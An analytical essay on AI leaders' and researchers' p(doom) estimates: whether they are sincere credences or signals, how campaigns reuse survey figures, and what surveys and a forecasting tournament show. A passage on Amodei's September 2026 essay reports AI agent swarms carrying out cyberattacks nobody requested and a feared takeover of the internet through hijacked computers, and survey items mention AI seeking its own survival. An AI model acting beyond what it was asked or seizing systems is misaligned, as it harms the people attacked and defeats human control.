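On 17 September 2025, the head of the news site Axios asked Dario Amodei for his p(doom) on stage in Washington. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei said he really hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". A post reproduced in TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the question as how likely it was "that AI ends in disaster", which covers much more than extinction. Amodei's two figures add up to 100%, so they leave no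 room for a future in which AI is merely disappointing. He was probably dividing the future roughly into good and bad rather than reporting a careful estimate.

He also wanted the government to act. Axios (2025) reported that at the same event he attacked the Trump administration for letting American companies sell chips to China, and said the state might have to support white-collar workers who lost their jobs to AI. *The CEO of a $183 Billion AI Startup* (Shibu, 2025) reported that Anthropic had raised billions of dollars that month and was valued at $183 billion. A ban on chip sales would have held back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and neither request would have slowed Anthropic down.

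Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has put the risk at 10–20%. In July 2025, after xAI released Grok 4, he said that AI would most likely be good, and that if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". He wasn't asking anyone to do anything, and his remark is consistent with an 80–90% chance of a good outcome.

Sam Altman, in an interview published in October 2025, and Demis Hassabis, on a podcast in February 2024, both put their p(doom) above 0%. Altman wanted people to take the risk seriously and Hassabis wanted more research, but even LeCun, whose own figure is under 0.01%, could agree with theirs. Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculated in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a planner acting for all humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of AI catastrophe, but the planner would still need to know roughly how low the risk is. Sundar Pichai, the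 head of Google, told an interviewer in 2025 that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", which is more informative than "above 0%" even though it includes no number.

By June 2024, Marc Andreessen's publicly stated p(doom) was 0%. Taken literally, this means that no evidence could change his mind. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, because AI is code that people write and run, not a living thing with motives. Someone who thinks the question is confused could sincerely answer 0%. But Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and in the same essay he urged governments to let them build as fast as they could. His colleague Vijay Pande made a weaker claim in Fortune (2023), that there was "little evidence right now that the machine apocalypse is nigh".

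Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, said the risk from China was orders of magnitude higher than the risk of "sentient AI killing us" (Fortune, 2023). If a financial interest is a reason to discount Amodei's 25%, it is also a reason to discount what investors such as Khosla say.

### Warning, advertisement, cover or bargaining

In January 2026 Amodei published a 19,000-word essay on the dangers of AI, which he called an attempt "to jolt people awake", according to Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*. His 25% figure may also be an honest warning from someone who believes the danger is large and wants people to act.

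Critics see these figures as advertising, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* says that alarm about AI's powers "supports OpenAI's sales pitch" to investors and future employees. But Hinton has no AI company to promote, and his 10–20% is close to Amodei's figure. Altman and Hassabis have AI products to sell, yet they avoid naming a number. When Hubinger's post was called fear marketing, Axios pointed out that influential people in the field had held similar views for years. So the fear is older than Anthropic's plan to sell shares, though the company could still benefit from it. Hubinger also admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, which a company would be unlikely to advertise.

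A leader might also state a risk to protect himself from later blame, since he can say after a disaster that he warned everyone. "Above 0%" protects him best, because no outcome could prove it wrong. Companies that sell shares have a similar legal motive, since American law requires them to disclose the main risks to investors. Lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of, so the mention of a catastrophe in a share prospectus is weak evidence that executives expect one. It would be more revealing if a company described a danger more mildly in its prospectus than its chief executive did on stage.

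Finally, a figure can be an opening position in bargaining over regulation. Jensen Huang had in effect accused Amodei of making AI sound so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". He said his sense of urgency came from his father's death in 2006, from an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% within three or four years. His denial doesn't settle whether he was bargaining, since a skilled negotiator would also have denied it.

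If Amodei were using the number to bargain, it should change with his demands. He had already given 25% before September 2025, and Scribner still reported his range as 10–25% a year later. His demands changed over that period. Semafor summarised his January 2026 essay as a case for controls on chip exports, research into safe AI and rules on transparency, and by September he wanted the whole industry to slow down. This counts against the idea that he adjusts the number to suit each demand. But an unchanged number also fits poorly with reading it as a credence, because Amodei says AI began advancing drastically faster in the summer of 2026. Scribner may have been repeating an old figure, so an interviewer should ask Amodei whether he still holds it.

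Months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime, according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). In 2025 he would go no further than "above 0%", although he should have become more alarming once he had something to sell if he were using fear to sell it. The early remark sounds like a joke, so it is weak evidence of his credence at the time. Still, the contrast suggests that commercial pressure can make a leader's public statements less alarming as well as more.

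Private statements would be better evidence of what executives believe. If an executive gives the board, his family and the press the same number, he is probably not tailoring it to impress customers or win over legislators. If Coxon is right that executives soften their fears for the press, their private figures will be higher than their public ones.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest would also help show what the speaker believes. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. They gave up well-paid jobs, which is good evidence of their own fears but not of what their former bosses believe. It is hard to say which figure goes against a chief executive's interest, because a high one may both impress investors and provoke legislators. A clearer case would be a company saying its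 new model was too dangerous to sell and then not selling it.

### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, days after Coxon resigned, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

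He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This claim is much more definite than "25% really, really badly" because it specifies an event, a cost and a period that ends in September 2027, although "could" means he won't have been wrong if nothing happens.

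Dario Amodei's rivals backed his call to slow down within hours. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators, according to *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026). Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right", according to *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026). In Searle's terms, Altman's reply included a commissive, a promise that critics can hold him to, while Musk's was only an assertion.

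Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei believes what he says but argued that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf wrote that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. He thought every proposal in Amodei's essay would benefit Anthropic. He expected the outside evaluators to be ineffective because, if they earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff working beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, shared many of Amodei's concerns but opposed his plan. He objected to leaving such a technology in the hands of a few American companies and wanted them to publish their models for anyone to run.

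Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of hype and of trying to shape the rules in its own favour. He also said he hadn't thought a pause made sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them, in his view, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A critic could reply that a slowdown became more attractive to him once Anthropic was ahead. Both explanations fit the timing. If he feared the technology, he would still want everyone to slow down after Anthropic fell behind, but he would lose interest if he had been protecting its lead.

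Karpf's view shows why it helps to judge the figure and the policy separately. Amodei could sincerely believe in a 25% risk and still favour remedies that suit his company, perhaps without noticing.

### Officials and campaigners

On 6 December 2023 the US Senate held a closed forum on "doomsday scenarios". Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking everyone for their p(doom), according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). One participant called this "kind of surreal" and said the answers varied widely and some people declined to give one. The question wasn't in Schumer's prepared remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), in which he promised to discuss the risks "in concrete and sober terms" and said the aim was not to cause panic.

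Axios (2023) reported that the guests included the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, and a partner at Andreessen's firm. They were answering in front of senators and each other, so they had good reason to consider how their numbers would sound. Schumer said afterwards that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected. They may have been calmer than their reputations suggested, or they may have toned down their answers for the senators. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reported that Todd Young, another of the organisers, warned against sorting the risk into "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level". Schumer could learn his guests' views by asking for their figures, but he wouldn't give reporters his own, which would have become a headline.

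Lina Khan gave a p(doom) of about 15%. She used to chair the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, so a listener could easily mistake her personal guess for a regulator's finding. Karpf cites her recent argument that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. That argument would be just as good if her p(doom) were zero.

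The campaign group PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, includes Khan's figure in its *List of p(doom) values*. The list ranks the estimates of well-known people alongside familiar dangers, such as a gunshot wound to the chest and a year's risk of a shark attack. One pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, a risk of about 17%, falls between Amodei's and Khan's estimates. Ten pulls, which would kill the player about 84% of the time if he spun the cylinder before each one, fall between Yudkowsky's and Hendrycks's. The comparisons make the estimates vivid, but setting them beside odds that anyone can calculate, like those of Russian roulette, also makes them look firmer than they are.

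PauseAI ranks people's p(doom) figures on one scale, though it warns readers that people define doom differently and often leave out a time span. Its list puts Jan Leike's 10–90% beside the 50% given by Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI, which makes Leike's great uncertainty look like an even chance. PauseAI's own founder, Joep Meindertsma, is listed at 40%, with a note that the other 60% is largely "we can pause", so his figure depends on how likely he thinks his campaign is to succeed. The page ends by telling readers that, however high their p(doom) is, they probably agree that companies shouldn't gamble with the future, and that they should join.

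Khan, Musk and the others on the list may have reported honest credences, even though PauseAI then used the figures in an appeal to join. The list also reaches readers who never see that appeal, because Scribner's news explainer linked to the list for the range of estimates.

### The plane comparison

The best-known p(doom) figure in campaigning comes from a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. In a *New York Times* essay in March 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had said there was a 10% chance of a crash. Later writers repeated the 10% figure but changed almost all the other details.

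| Version | Who gives the estimate | What might happen | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, 2022 | Half the researchers who answered | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 10% or more |
| Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023 | Half the engineers who built the plane | A crash that kills everyone on board | 10% |
| Jacobin, 2024 | Nearly half of machine learning researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | At least 10% |
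| Axios, 2026 | Boeing's head of safety | The next generation of aircraft "ends in catastrophe" | One in ten |
| Hinton, 2026 | Nobody in particular | A bus crash | 10% |

Harari, Harris and Raskin opened their essay with the plane analogy, which replaced a broad category of outcomes with certain death, and researchers from across the field with the engineers who built the plane. They then described the survey fairly accurately, including the part about disempowerment. They mentioned that the survey had gone to over 700 people, but only 162 had answered the question about losing control of AI, so "half" meant about 81. Jacobin restored the careful wording. The Axios and Hinton versions omit the survey, and therefore also omit that about half of the experts gave a figure below 10%.

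The comparison also hides a difference in time. An airline passenger faces the risk for the few hours of one flight. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* points out that the researchers' 10% can't be converted into a yearly risk because their survey set no date.

A passenger can also stay at home and lose only a trip. Amodei thinks humanity would lose much more by not building AI, because AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. On his view, humanity is more like a sick patient deciding whether to have an operation that kills one patient in ten. The patient might reasonably accept if the disease were likely to kill him anyway. Campaigners can answer that the patient gets to choose, whereas the companies are imposing the risk on everyone, and that a patient who could make the operation safer by waiting a few years would usually wait.

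### Choosing a true statement for its effect

People who choose a figure for its effect can still be sincere. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking may skip the duller statistics and tell him that smoking kills about half of those who never quit. She picks that fact because it is frightening, but she also believes it, so she meets Searle's condition for a sincere assertion. Likewise, Amodei can state 25% to shock people into paying attention and be sincere, provided his credence is about 25%.

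The defence doesn't cover someone who uses a true statement to create a false belief. If a campaigner knows that half the researchers gave less than 10% but lets his audience think the whole field agrees on 10%, he is misleading them, even if every word he says is accurate. Amodei did better in Washington, where he gave his audience both the 25% and the 75%, though most newspapers put only the 25% in the headline.

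## What surveys of researchers and the public show

When Andreessen puts his p(doom) at 0% or Yampolskiy puts his at 99.9%, admirers and critics both hear it. Respondents to an anonymous survey have no such audience, so if researchers still give figures well above zero there, those figures are harder to explain as social signals.

Anonymity doesn't remove every social influence. If Hanson and Williams are right that people come to believe what their group rewards, a researcher will give the group's number anonymously too, because she believes it. She might also hope to sway the published results, but one answer has little effect. In a survey with 1,321 answers, changing one from an honest 20% to 100% would raise the average by 0.06 percentage points and would probably not change the median (the middle answer).

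### Figures given in private

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone with a p(doom) of 2% and someone with a p(doom) of 60% could both favour that, so we can't infer researchers' p(doom) from this result. The main source of probability estimates is still a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The group repeated the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the 2024 results as "coming soon".

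*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 answers. The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022, and offered each person $50. About 15%, or 2,778 people, took part. Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. All respondents also saw a broader question, to be answered on the assumption that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

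| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction, if such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

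Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so at least a large minority of AI researchers will state a substantial p(doom) in private. About 55% of the respondents who answered a question on the subject thought that people's concerns about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Since 58% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, at least roughly one in eight must hold both views. A researcher who dismisses talk of doom in conversation may therefore still give a figure of 5% in a survey.

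These averages would be too high if researchers who fear AI were more likely to respond. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the survey, gave several reasons to doubt this. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

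Some sceptics did avoid the survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought the questions presupposed an existential risk. In 2024 Grace invited people who had ignored the survey to explain why. Only 12 replied, and two mentioned fears that such research could have harmful effects, such as drawing attention away from present-day problems. Twelve replies are too few to estimate how many others shared those fears.

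Researchers also sound much less worried about extinction when they choose the topic themselves. In summer 2024, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. The team sorted the answers by hand (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*), and only 3% of the researchers named existential risks. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of them saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9% saw more risks. Grace pointed out that only 4% of the people the team contacted replied.

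The two results are compatible. A researcher who thinks extinction is 5% likely can reasonably worry more about faked videos, which she may think are certain. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents considered false information a substantial or extreme concern. But people who rarely think about extinction also give a number when asked about it directly, and some of them may not have had one until they saw the question.

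### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

On the broadest extinction question, at least half of the respondents gave 5% or less. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 47% gave 10% or more. That leaves at most about 3% who could have given an answer in between, such as 7% or 8%. The respondents were probably just rounding. We would also expect social signals to bunch at conventional values, but these respondents had nobody to impress.

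Because so many researchers answer exactly 5%, the median can stay the same even when many of them change their estimates. The median probability they gave for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Yet between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

Grace thought it unlikely that 5% was a polite way of writing "practically never", because someone whose real guess was one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1%. She also asked what 10% and 50% would then mean, since many respondents gave those figures. Her argument works against a real guess of one in a million, but less well against one of 2% or 3%. She used the 5% median among people who had barely considered the subject to show that worried researchers hadn't skewed the survey. That median may equally show that people write 5% when they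 think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out.

The answer "50%" has a similar problem. In 1999 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that many people who give it use it like the phrase "fifty-fifty", to mean that they have no idea. Unlike people who use it that way, someone who holds 50% as a credence has a definite opinion and should be ready to reject both 20% and 80%.

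If one respondent in ten wrote 50% to mean "no idea", those answers would contribute five of the 16 percentage points in the mean for the broadest question, and the median might not change. The question about long-run effects left less room for this, because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, and someone with no idea had no reason to put half on the worst one. The mean for this question was only 9%, even though respondents had to assume that extremely capable machines would exist, which should if anything have raised the figure. Answers of 50% that meant "no idea" would help to explain the difference, but so would the format, which reminded respondents of good outcomes that the other questions left out.

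Surveys that offer words instead of numbers avoid false answers of 50%, but people can interpret the words differently. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 poll in which YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% answered "somewhat" or "very" likely. "Somewhat likely" might mean 20% to one person and 60% to another, so the poll doesn't show that most Americans have a p(doom) above 50%. The same problem affects a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, cited by Grace and colleagues, in which 36% agreed it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. A linguist who thought this 5% likely could honestly have agreed or disagreed.

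### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each researcher one version of a question about the probability of extinction from AI. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind, yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question, and their mean was 3.2 points higher. No individual gave contradictory answers, because each saw only one version. But with random assignment, the groups should have held almost the same opinions, and chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in 100.

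Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people rated an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowned over 1,000 people as more likely than a flood that drowned that many anywhere in North America for any reason. Or some researchers may have taken the loss-of-control question to mean "if we can't control AI, how likely is extinction?", which asks for a conditional probability that could properly be higher.

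The choice of wording has had consequences outside the survey. Harari, Harris and Raskin took the 10% in their plane comparison from the 2022 survey's loss-of-control question. The survey's broader question had a median of 5%. If they had used that figure, they would have written that half the engineers saw a 5% chance of a crash, which would still be too high a risk to board.

Researchers' answers about timing vary much more. In its first survey, in 2016, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the two dates should be close. The researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by about 2061 and every occupation by about 2138. In the 2023 survey, the dates were 2047 and 2116, still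 about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues pointed out that only the researchers asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations also came after several others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver.

Such excuses apply less to another comparison from 2023, in which only the form of the answer changed. Half the researchers estimated how many years it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of being able to do every task, and their combined answer was 17 years. The other half estimated the probability of this by fixed dates, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% for 34 years. Anyone who expects a 50% chance within 17 years must expect at least a 50% chance within 20, so at least one of these forecasts misrepresents what researchers in general believe. The public's answers have shifted far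 more when given as odds instead of percentages.

About 7% of respondents (196 people) contradicted themselves by giving at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, such as a higher chance that machines would reach a milestone within 10 years than within 20. Grace and colleagues treated these answers as mistakes and removed them.

### Familiarity with the arguments

If p(doom) figures report credences, people who know the same arguments should give more similar figures. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how familiar 111 AI experts were with ideas from safety research and asked how much they agreed with nine statements about the danger from AI. The respondents didn't give probabilities, and only about one in ten people replied to Field's emails.

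Experts who knew the safety literature were generally more worried. Field asked about "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew the idea well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Experts who knew this term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers (the correlation squared).

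Field suggested that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The weak correlation between knowing the research and worrying about the risks could also arise because worried people seek out the research, or because people pick up the vocabulary and the worry together when they join a community. King called p(doom) a shibboleth, and the term "instrumental convergence" would mark group membership even better. About ten of Field's respondents were professional safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated "catastrophic risks are overstated" at 1.57 on average, while academics gave it 3.27. Ten people who share a vocabulary and a worry could account for much of a correlation this weak, so it is worth checking whether it holds among the academics alone.

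Field also ran an experiment in which each expert read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story about AI misuse, and then rated the statements again. Hardly any of the experts changed their answers, and the warnings had no clearly greater effect than the news story. We would expect this from people loyal to a side, but also from experts who had already heard the arguments or who don't change their minds after five minutes of reading.

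People who work on AI risk full time give much higher probabilities than other researchers. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety, gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9%. Thinking about the subject may raise people's estimates, but people with high estimates are also the most likely to make a career of it.

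### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised objections for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the anonymous answers that 89 attendees gave by phone before and after the event.

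Beforehand, the median answer was already "40–60%", ten times the median among AI researchers. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, an assumption the AI Impacts version didn't include. They also chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number. "40–60%" was the middle range and was labelled "roughly a coin flip", so it was an easy choice for anyone who had no idea. Only 17% were very or completely confident in their answer.

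Afterwards the median answer rose to "60–80%", although 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer as before. Another 29 gave a higher answer and six gave a lower one. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved most. Nine of them went up and none went down, and their confidence rose more than any other group's. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two went down and none went up.

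Soares's arguments may have persuaded the newcomers, in which case they changed their estimates as people with honest credences should. They may also have felt that a higher number was the expected answer after an hour in that room, as Kestin and Soares acknowledged. Anonymous polling reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. In addition, 40 people answered beforehand but not afterwards, and some of them may have left unconvinced. Another poll a month later would have shown whether the newcomers kept their new estimates away from the speaker and the crowd.

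Before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave much the same estimates as those who didn't, so the link Field found between familiarity and concern didn't appear. This audience may not be a fair test of that link, because people who had read the arguments and dismissed them had little reason to come.

### Signals, vague beliefs and invented answers

People might give unstable answers because they are signalling, because their credences are vague, or because they had no credence until they were asked. These explanations make different predictions.

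| Explanation | What would change the answer | What the same person would write a month later, in private |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling | A different audience, or words that one side favours | The figure they privately believe, whatever they say in public |
| Vague credence | Anything that draws attention to another part of the range they find plausible | Another figure from the same range |
| Invented answer | Whatever the question brings to mind | A figure with little connection to the earlier one |

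Signalling is a poor explanation for the timing results. The researchers answered anonymously, and it is hard to see which group would reward someone for predicting that jobs will be automated 70 years after tasks. Their answers still changed with the wording of the question, so a similar change in someone's p(doom) is not, by itself, evidence of signalling.

The surveys can't reliably separate vague credences from invented ones, because most respondents answered one version of a question, once. The medians for extinction stayed between 5% and 10% however AI Impacts phrased the question, which suggests that researchers have at least a rough view. But people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, and 7% of respondents gave probabilities that couldn't all be true, which hints that some figures were invented. Telling the two apart would require asking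 each researcher for a range as well as a single figure, then asking again weeks later in different words. Someone with a vague credence should give a new figure inside the old range.

These results also apply less well to the people whose p(doom) figures make the news. Yudkowsky and LeCun have argued about AI for years, so they are unlikely to be inventing an answer when a reporter asks. They also answer in public, unlike the survey respondents. Anonymous surveys show that many researchers privately give figures like 5% or 10%, but not whether a particular person's public figure matches the one they would give in private.

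## What a forecasting tournament with incentives showed

Respondents to AI Impacts' survey gave their probabilities once, and nobody challenged them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve predictions, collected the same kind of probabilities in its four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants wrote out their reasons, argued with people who disagreed, and could earn money for forecasting well.

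### How the tournament worked

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate short-term forecasts on questions such as who would win a foreign election. The other 80 were experts, including 32 on AI and smaller numbers on nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They had all volunteered for months of work, so neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks seriously.

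Participants first recorded their forecasts privately. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, compared reasons and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams and let them argue. Finally, everyone read the other teams' forecasts and could revise their own once more. In total, participants wrote over five million words of explanation.

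Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described the rewards in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The organisers set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-range forecasts, using a proper scoring rule, under which people do best on average by stating their true credences. Such bonuses couldn't work for extinction by 2100, because few people care about winning $10 that far in the future. For these questions, participants weren't paid for their own estimates but earned money by predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament also rewarded persuasive explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

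The tournament's best-known figures are participants' own estimates, which didn't affect their pay. Suppose a participant gives a 20% chance of extinction from AI and expects the superforecasters' median to be 1%. She does best by predicting 1% for them, but her own answer of 20% doesn't change what she earns, whether or not she believes it. So the tournament can't show whether p(doom) figures become less extreme when money depends on them.

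The organisers paid people to predict each other because feedback on the accuracy of existential risk forecasts comes so slowly. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that this makes ordinary tournaments a poor fit for the subject, and that skill at predicting other forecasters' judgements could supplement that feedback. Karger described an experiment on short-range questions in which 500 members of the public forecast without payment, 500 earned money for accuracy and 500 for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid group. But people in that experiment could reasonably expect superforecasters to be nearly right, and nobody knows whether superforecasters are nearly right about 2100.

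### Four months without agreement

The experts' final estimates were higher than the superforecasters' for almost every danger.

| Event by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2% |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Asteroids or other non-human causes bring about extinction | 0.004% | about 0.004% |
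| Humanity goes extinct from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The agreement on asteroids counts against the idea that experts exaggerate every danger or can't reason about small probabilities. Both groups could start from the same long records of asteroid impacts, while no comparable records exist for AI.

In their first, private forecasts, the AI experts had put extinction from AI at 6% and the superforecasters had put it at 0.5%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' final figure was still eight times as high as the superforecasters'. If both groups had averaged the two initial forecasts in log-odds with equal weight, they would have ended near 1.8%. Instead, the superforecasters moved slightly further from the experts' original forecast.

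The drop in the experts' forecast from 6% to 3% is hard to interpret. Karger said news about AI safety might have reassured them. Many experts also left before the end. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

The experts' median estimate fell after they joined teams of like-minded colleagues. This gives some support to the credence reading, because people who think a higher number will win their own side's approval might be expected to raise their estimates in such a team. But one participant wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness", which would keep the two sides apart even if everyone was sincere.

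Participants also gave more mundane explanations for the failure to agree. By the time the two sides met, they were tired, and the rules no longer required them to post. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting more than a week for comments. By then he had forgotten his reasoning. Karger thought some of the conversations were excellent and others were like an argument between ten-year-olds. Sometimes a participant would cite a published estimate, and a superforecaster would dismiss it as "one random philosopher's beliefs".

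### Bolder forecasts at longer range

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, suggested that people reason more loosely when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. The participants most convinced of the danger from AI made particularly extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Someone who overstates what AI will do by 2024 risks embarrassment within two years, but she runs no such risk with a forecast for 2100, so she is freer to look for evidence that supports what she already thinks.

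This resembles Hanson's idea that beliefs are most like clothes when being wrong does the believer the least harm. The worried participants may still have been sincere, since people can believe conclusions they reached carelessly. The explanation could apply equally to a sceptic who gives a figure of 0.01% for 2100, since nobody will be able to embarrass him for being wrong either.

A simpler explanation is that the annual risk rises with time. An AI researcher who expects dangerous systems in the 2040s should give a low probability of extinction by 2030 and a much higher one by 2100. The AI experts' medians were 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. If the risk is spread evenly within each period, these figures imply an annual risk about 20 times as high between 2030 and 2050 as before 2030. The superforecasters were more sceptical, with medians of 0.0001%, 0.03% and 0.38%, but their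 figures imply a rise of more than a hundredfold, so if a steep rise is a sign of loose reasoning, it is a sign of it in both groups.

Forecasters in the same tournament also expected pandemic risk to rise. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy converted their forecasts of an engineered pathogen killing over 1% of humanity into annual risks. The experts' figure rose from 0.18% a year in the 2020s to 0.35% in 2030 to 2050, and the superforecasters' rose from 0.04% to 0.06%. Clancy called this weak evidence, because the changes were small compared with the disagreement among forecasters and there were only 14 biosecurity experts. Still, it shows that forecasters can expect a technology to become more dangerous without having a strong view about AI.

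The most worried participants overestimated other people's figures, which rising risk doesn't explain. They may have done so because people commonly assume that others think as they do, and someone whose friends all fear AI is more likely to assume that others fear it too. This mistake is easier to understand if the worried participants believed the numbers they gave. A person who privately believed 2% and said 20% for effect would know that sensible people could believe 2%, and would lose money by predicting that everyone else would say 20%. She might still predict it to stay consistent with her stated figure, though the prize gave her a reason not to.

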